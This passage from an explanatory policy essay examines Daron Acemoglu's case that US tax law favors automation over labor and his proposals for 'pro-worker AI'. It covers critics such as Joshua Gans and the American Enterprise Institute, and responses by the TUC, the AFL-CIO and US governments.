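US law has moved away from Acemoglu's recommendation. Congress introduced a 30% first-year deduction in 2002, raised it to 50% for most of the following years, and set it at 100% for 2018 to 2022, after which it began to phase out. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently restored the 100% deduction, as the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) noted. The center, which Acemoglu co-directs, still gives the effective rates as 25.5% and 5%, using the 2020 estimates.

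The 2025 act also lets firms deduct domestic research spending immediately, instead of over five years as they had been required to do since 2022. Much of this spending goes to the wages of scientists and programmers, so the provision doesn't clearly favor capital over labor. It applies equally to research into tools that replace workers and research into tools that help them.

Equipment deductions matter only indirectly to many firms that use AI. A company that rents an AI system from a cloud provider deducts the fee immediately, just as it deducts wages. It benefits from bonus depreciation only if the provider passes on its tax savings on data centers. The remaining tax advantage of AI over an employee comes mostly from payroll and income taxes, which is another reason to think a payroll tax cut would reduce the bias more than trimming deductions would.

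### Who took up the argument

Acemoglu's own institutions spread the paper first, so their coverage isn't evidence that it influenced anyone else. Brookings' *Does the U.S. tax code favor automation?* summarized it for general readers, and MIT Sloan publicized a shorter version that an MIT task force had issued.

The clearest outside use is by IMF staff. In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024) cited the 2020 paper to explain why a tax on automation might be desirable, and repeated its condition that governments must be unable to adjust general taxes on labor and capital. They advised against special taxes on AI, which they thought would be hard to operate and would slow productivity growth. But they also said governments should reconsider corporate tax incentives that encourage rapid displacement of workers, and strengthen general taxes on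 capital income. This is close to what Acemoglu proposed to the Senate.

The IMF economists made their own comparison of taxes on software and computers with taxes on buildings, using data from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Most countries taxed software and computers more heavily than buildings, but some, including the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, taxed them more lightly. Supplying the data does not mean the OECD endorsed the argument. The IMF economists also reviewed evidence that software tends to replace labor while machinery tends to complement it. If that is right, Acemoglu's headline figure is too crude, because it treats equipment and software alike.

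In the IMF staff note's own simulations, a temporary automation tax improved welfare if AI displaced workers very quickly and finding new work was costly, but it reduced average wages. If the disruption was modest, the tax was likely to do harm. This part of the analysis draws on several other economists, and the note represents the views of the staff who wrote it, not of the IMF.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) reports a similar gap in the European Union, with average tax rates of 37.0% on labor income and 19.6% on capital income. The difference ranges from 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. These rates are taxes actually paid as a share of income, including property and wealth taxes, so they show how much revenue a government might lose if income shifted from workers to owners, but not how strongly the tax system encourages firms to buy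 machines.

American politicians have been more interested in new taxes than in equal treatment of capital and labor. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff for Senator Bernie Sanders, recommended a robot tax on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. The recommendation was one sentence long, with no rate, definition of a robot or citation. Elsewhere the staff cited Acemoglu and Restrepo on inequality and on the loss of new tasks, which shows that they knew his research but not that he was the source of the tax. Rinehart (2025) responded in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, three days after the report appeared.

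Proposals to tax robots are much older than the 2020 paper. A US senator proposed a tax on automation in 1940, and Bill Gates called for a robot tax in 2017. That same year South Korea reduced its tax breaks for investment in robotics, which is closer to Acemoglu's remedy than most American proposals are. Gates gave the same diagnosis as Acemoglu when he said that "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Pringle, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, 2026), but he had supported the tax before Acemoglu and his coauthors published their estimates. Brynjolfsson also made this diagnosis in *The Turing Trap* (2022), which compares the top federal tax rate of 37% on wages with 20% on long-term capital gains.

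By October 2026 there were many proposals to tax AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a robot tax and "labor-capital tax parity" as separate options. Acemoglu draws the same distinction, though a tax specialist could have reached it without him. *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) describes progressive proposals to tax the energy that data centers use or tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a bill that would spend the proceeds of a token tax on jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. A token tax would raise the price of AI that helps an electrician diagnose a fault as much as the price of AI that replaces a call-center worker, so it is even further from Acemoglu's proposal than a robot tax.

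## Redirecting technology: unions, think tanks and governments

Equal tax rates would remove one reason to replace people with machines, but firms can only buy tools that exist, so Acemoglu also wants governments to influence what gets invented. In a short MIT policy memo, *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) proposed that the United States equalize taxes, fund research into AI that complements workers, limit workplace surveillance, and create a team of AI experts inside the federal government. The experts would help regulators and advise publicly funded schools and health programs on whether products sold as helpful to workers were good enough to adopt. They endorsed worker voice less strongly, writing that it "could also be helpful".

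They cited three studies as evidence that such AI was feasible. In one, programmers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished a task about 56% faster. In another, ChatGPT helped office workers write faster and better, and the weakest writers improved most. In the third, an AI assistant raised customer-service agents' productivity by about 14%, and new agents took three months to reach a level that had previously taken ten.

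Acemoglu took a revised version to the Senate's AI workforce forum in November 2023. He suggested a new federal agency, perhaps called the "National Institutes of Computing", to coordinate the research. He also suggested clearer property rights over data, to give companies a reason to invest in better data. None of his four proposals mentioned unions or worker voice. He warned that higher minimum wages could encourage firms to automate more, now that AI gives them more ways to do it.

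### What counts as pro-worker AI

The fullest version of the program is the February 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at Brookings. In it, Acemoglu and colleagues defined pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". By expertise they meant the know-how that a particular task requires, such as welding or translation. Expertise commands high pay only if someone needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both keep people safe in traffic, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

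The paper sorts technologies into five types.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: makes workers better at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: makes machines better at their existing tasks | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
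| Automation: moves tasks from people to machines | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling: lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: produces work that needs new expertise | Ethernet and fiber-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |

A better tool for electricians may not benefit them. Suppose it lets each electrician install 20% more cable in a day, but competition cuts the price of installing a meter of cable by 25%. Customers gain from the lower price, but each electrician brings in 10% less money a day.

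New tasks avoid this problem because nobody was doing them before. For example, Ethernet and fiber optics created a need for people who could plan, install and maintain complex networks, and there were no established network installers to lose out. More than six in ten Americans working in 2018 were in occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

Not every new job counts as new work, though. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider these closer to "more work" than to new work, because people can learn them quickly and the pay is low. A technology is therefore clearly pro-worker only if the new tasks it creates require scarce expertise. A government deciding what to fund may not be able to tell whether a technology's new tasks will require such expertise.

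They illustrated the differences with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000. The first gives instructions detailed enough for an untrained person to maintain a plane, which would lower mechanics' pay. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but also helps novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, a growing field with few established workers. Only the third creates new tasks without exposing existing workers to more competition.

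In 2023, Acemoglu cited three AI tools to the Senate to show that pro-worker gains were "not hypothetical". All three would be ambiguous under the stricter 2026 definition. Copilot looks labor-augmenting because it helps programmers do what they already did, while the writing and customer-service tools look closer to expertise-leveling because the least skilled workers gained most.

In the paper's most convincing existing example, developers at a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts text to speech and back, so that couriers with hearing impairments could talk to customers by phone. The gap in customer ratings between them and other couriers closed. The tool clearly made these workers' skills more valuable, but phoning a customer wasn't a new task, so this example doesn't fit neatly either.

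### Nine policies

Four of the paper's nine policy directions concern government spending: using governments' influence in health care and education, hiring AI experts, directing research grants, and running competitions with prizes. The other five are equal taxes, stronger antitrust enforcement, worker voice, looser occupational licensing, and protection against "expertise theft". Expertise theft means companies training AI on people's work without paying them, including employees whom the AI may then replace.

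Acemoglu and colleagues conceded that pro-worker technology is hard to target in the abstract. They would start with health care and education because AI could support skilled staff there and governments already pay much of the bill. In 2023, public insurance programs paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care. Governments pay 92% of the cost of schools and 39% of the cost of higher education. They call the public the "majority stakeholder" in both sectors, but on these figures governments pay most of the cost only for schools. Still, public insurance programs spend $2.1 trillion a year on health care, which gives them a lot of influence over what hospitals buy. Medicare, for instance, could pay for more care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools.

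Their precedent is a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. In less than a decade, adoption rose from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all of them. This shows that a government can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can pick one that makes the staff more valuable.

### Can governments choose the right technology?

Months before his debate with Acemoglu on X, Joshua Gans argued in *WTF is pro worker AI* that the paper's definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to make that capability worth less. By this reasoning, he wrote, universal education isn't clearly pro-worker, because it reduced the advantage of those who could already read.

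A technology can meet the definition, since a new field can give workers new abilities that are also scarce. But the education example, like the cable robot, is a reason not to rank technologies by this label. Mass literacy left some people worse off, yet it did far more for workers than most new specialties have.

Gans also argued that nobody can reliably predict which category a tool will fall into. An AI teaching aid might let teachers do more sophisticated work, or it might let less qualified people teach. A better example is the paper's own comparison of Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks, with Amazon Flex, an app that directs and monitors delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guessed that the technology was much the same and that only the intention differed. They couldn't say whether employers would eventually find Empowerment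 Companion more profitable as a monitoring tool. If so, funding the right invention isn't enough, and someone also has to influence how employers use it. That is a stronger argument for worker voice than the paper's own brief section on the subject.

The American Enterprise Institute's blog post *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) builds on Gans's criticism. It adds that officials know less than businesses do about what a technology will lead to, and gives the example of GPS, which helped create ride-hailing and delivery apps that few planners would have foreseen. But the effect on drivers was mixed. By Acemoglu and colleagues' calculations, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average income fell from 67% to 55% of the national average.

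Both critics asked what market failure the program would correct. The paper names some, including the extra incentive to automate well-paid jobs and the dominance of companies that specialize in selling automation. Gans called the nine policies a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to such failures. This is too harsh on some of them. Equal taxes and antitrust enforcement address distortions that the economists described, and looser licensing would reduce one source of the premium pay that attracts automation. The criticism applies better to the proposals for government expertise and prizes, which are ways to carry out a policy but do not specify which technologies it should favor.

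The economists' ambitions were more limited than some critics imply. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Autor spoke at the paper's launch of steering AI "modestly", and Acemoglu said the effort would fail if it depended on government alone. He also wanted industry researchers to change their priorities, but the paper offers little guidance on how to bring that about.

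### The TUC's strategy

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 British unions, drew directly on the 2023 memo. The main text of the TUC's *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025) never names Acemoglu, but five of its endnotes cite his work. The TUC wants publicly funded research to raise productivity while "avoiding job cutting low productivity automation", another term for so-so automation. The two endnotes to that phrase cite the memo and an article by Acemoglu and Johnson in an IMF magazine.

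The TUC cited the memo twice more, in an edition from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. The three economists had promoted that edition to European readers in VoxEU's *How AI can become pro worker*. One citation supports the claim that employers may use AI to cut costs instead of expanding. The other supports a proposal to consider tax incentives for AI that augments labor rather than displacing it. For that proposal, the TUC also cited the IMF staff note on generative AI, which had used Acemoglu's tax paper. The remaining endnote cites his low forecast of AI's effect on productivity. The TUC listed the memo each time without its authors, so anyone searching the document for Acemoglu's name would miss three of the five citations.

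The TUC borrows most clearly from Acemoglu in research policy. His proposals concern what the research is for, but the TUC also cares about who takes part. It wants UK Research and Innovation, a public funding agency that received £25 billion over three years, to involve unions when it plans, funds and evaluates technology that affects work. It also wants unions, universities and companies to develop "worker-complementary technologies" together.

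Acemoglu and the TUC also favor different industries. Acemoglu chose health care, education and skilled trades, where he thinks AI can help workers more easily than it can replace them. The TUC's list includes finance, law, the creative industries and computer programming, because these are especially exposed to disruption. That makes sense for an organization that represents people whose jobs are at risk, but governments buy less from most of these industries and so have less influence over the tools they use.

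Much of the rest of the strategy owes nothing obvious to Acemoglu. The TUC wants legal limits on automated decisions about workers, and one third of board seats for elected worker directors at companies with more than 250 staff. The strategy also describes how, in 2016, Britain's Legal Aid Agency introduced a system to assess lawyers' fee claims without consulting the case workers who had been assessing them. The system got 19% of claims wrong, compared with 3% for the case workers, and a union representative was central to identifying the problem. The TUC used the case to show that managers should have asked the staff, though Acemoglu could also use it as an example of bad automation.

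### The AFL-CIO's principles

The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, published eight principles on AI in October 2025 and didn't mention Acemoglu. It put collective bargaining first, saying that employers should negotiate with unions before they introduce new technology. The fifth principle would require publicly funded AI research to include workers and unions. The federation also wants limits on surveillance, human review of automated decisions, and consent and payment when companies train AI on creative work.

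Several of these demands resemble Acemoglu's. But the AFL-CIO attributes the principles in a press release to input from workers and unions across industries, and it had its own Technology Institute from 2021, two years before the memo. The resemblance is also limited, because a research project with a union on its board could still produce a machine that replaces people. Acemoglu wants to change the aim of the research, and union participation is at most one way to do that.

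Acemoglu and unions differ more sharply over wages and skilled work. Unions exist largely to raise pay, and Acemoglu thinks higher pay may lead to automation. He also wants looser licensing so that, for example, junior craft workers can use AI to do some of senior workers' tasks. The AFL-CIO's principles don't discuss licensing, but they promote apprenticeships and union training centers. Credentials from these programs would be worth less if AI let people without them do the same work. Some union members would gain from looser licensing, such as nurses who could take over tasks from doctors.

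Bargaining rights would also cover more kinds of technology than Acemoglu's argument does. He objects to automation when it wastes resources or when better uses of AI go undeveloped. A union may want to negotiate even over a very productive machine, because its members could still lose their jobs.

### Older union demands

Unions were asking for a say in technology long before 2023. MIT Sloan's *AFL-CIO President Richard Trumka Calls For Greater Worker Say In Technology Decisions* reports a November 2019 speech at MIT in which Trumka asked, "Who has a say in the development of and deployment of technology?" Acemoglu and Restrepo had published their paper on new tasks earlier that year, so the date alone doesn't rule out some influence. The history of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) is better evidence that unions' demands arose independently. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker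 power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* traces the union's technology committees to the 1950s. In 1980 the CWA won an agreement from the Bell telephone companies for joint committees and six months' notice of new technology.

Virginia Doellgast, who studies labor relations at Cornell University, and Nell Geiser, the CWA's research director, wrote the brief. They cited a 2019 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, "The Wrong Kind of AI", for the claim that companies favor automation aimed at short-term savings. The same endnote cites Bivens and Zipperer, who think employers' power explains far more than the choice of technology does. Both explanations support giving workers a stronger voice, so Doellgast and Geiser didn't need to settle that dispute.

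The proposed remedy draws on the example of Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company. Its managers must consult an elected works council before buying new technology, and the two sides decide together whether to ban a tool or negotiate over its use. Under a 2010 agreement, automation should first replace subcontracted work, which gives employees less reason to fear it. Call-center workers could choose whether to use an AI assistant. Most used it and helped correct its mistakes. Managers reported better service scores and fewer repeat calls.

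This is one company, and the account of better service comes from its managers. The agreement also depends on German law, which gives works councils rights that American workers lack. But it shows in practical detail how workers can influence the use of AI, which Acemoglu's policy papers don't. In the United States, where unions represent only about 6% of private-sector workers, few employees could get such an agreement.

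American unions have still won some binding rules on technology. The Writers Guild's 2023 contract restricts AI-generated scripts and lets writers decide whether to use AI software. That year's contract at the delivery company UPS prohibits new technologies, including drones and driverless vehicles, that would eliminate significant parts of the workforce before 2028. The UPS rule applies however much money the technology would save, so it goes further than Acemoglu's case against wasteful automation. Equitable Growth doesn't connect either contract to his work.

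### What governments adopted

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, passed a year before the memo, is the closest federal law comes to giving unions a role in redirecting technology. It created a technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, a major public funder of American research. The TUC notes that Congress required the directorate to "incorporate a worker perspective through participation by labor organizations and workforce training organizations". Congress also required an advisory committee that included unions. In 2024 the AFL-CIO and the foundation announced a five-year partnership in which researchers would work with union members.

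The TUC's account does not link the law to Acemoglu, and the law's wording reflects the unions' demand for participation more than his demand for a particular kind of invention. By August 2025, the TUC considered the American programs under threat from the Trump administration.

The Biden administration also applied the idea to the government's own use of AI in March 2024, when the White House budget office encouraged federal agencies to consult their employees' unions on how they designed and used it. The guidance resembles the memo's call for worker voice, but Equitable Growth doesn't attribute it to the memo, and public-sector unions had their own reasons to want it. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance. Some states and cities have since adopted rules for buying AI that consider its effects on workers, a small-scale version of what Acemoglu wants governments to do with their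 spending on schools and hospitals.
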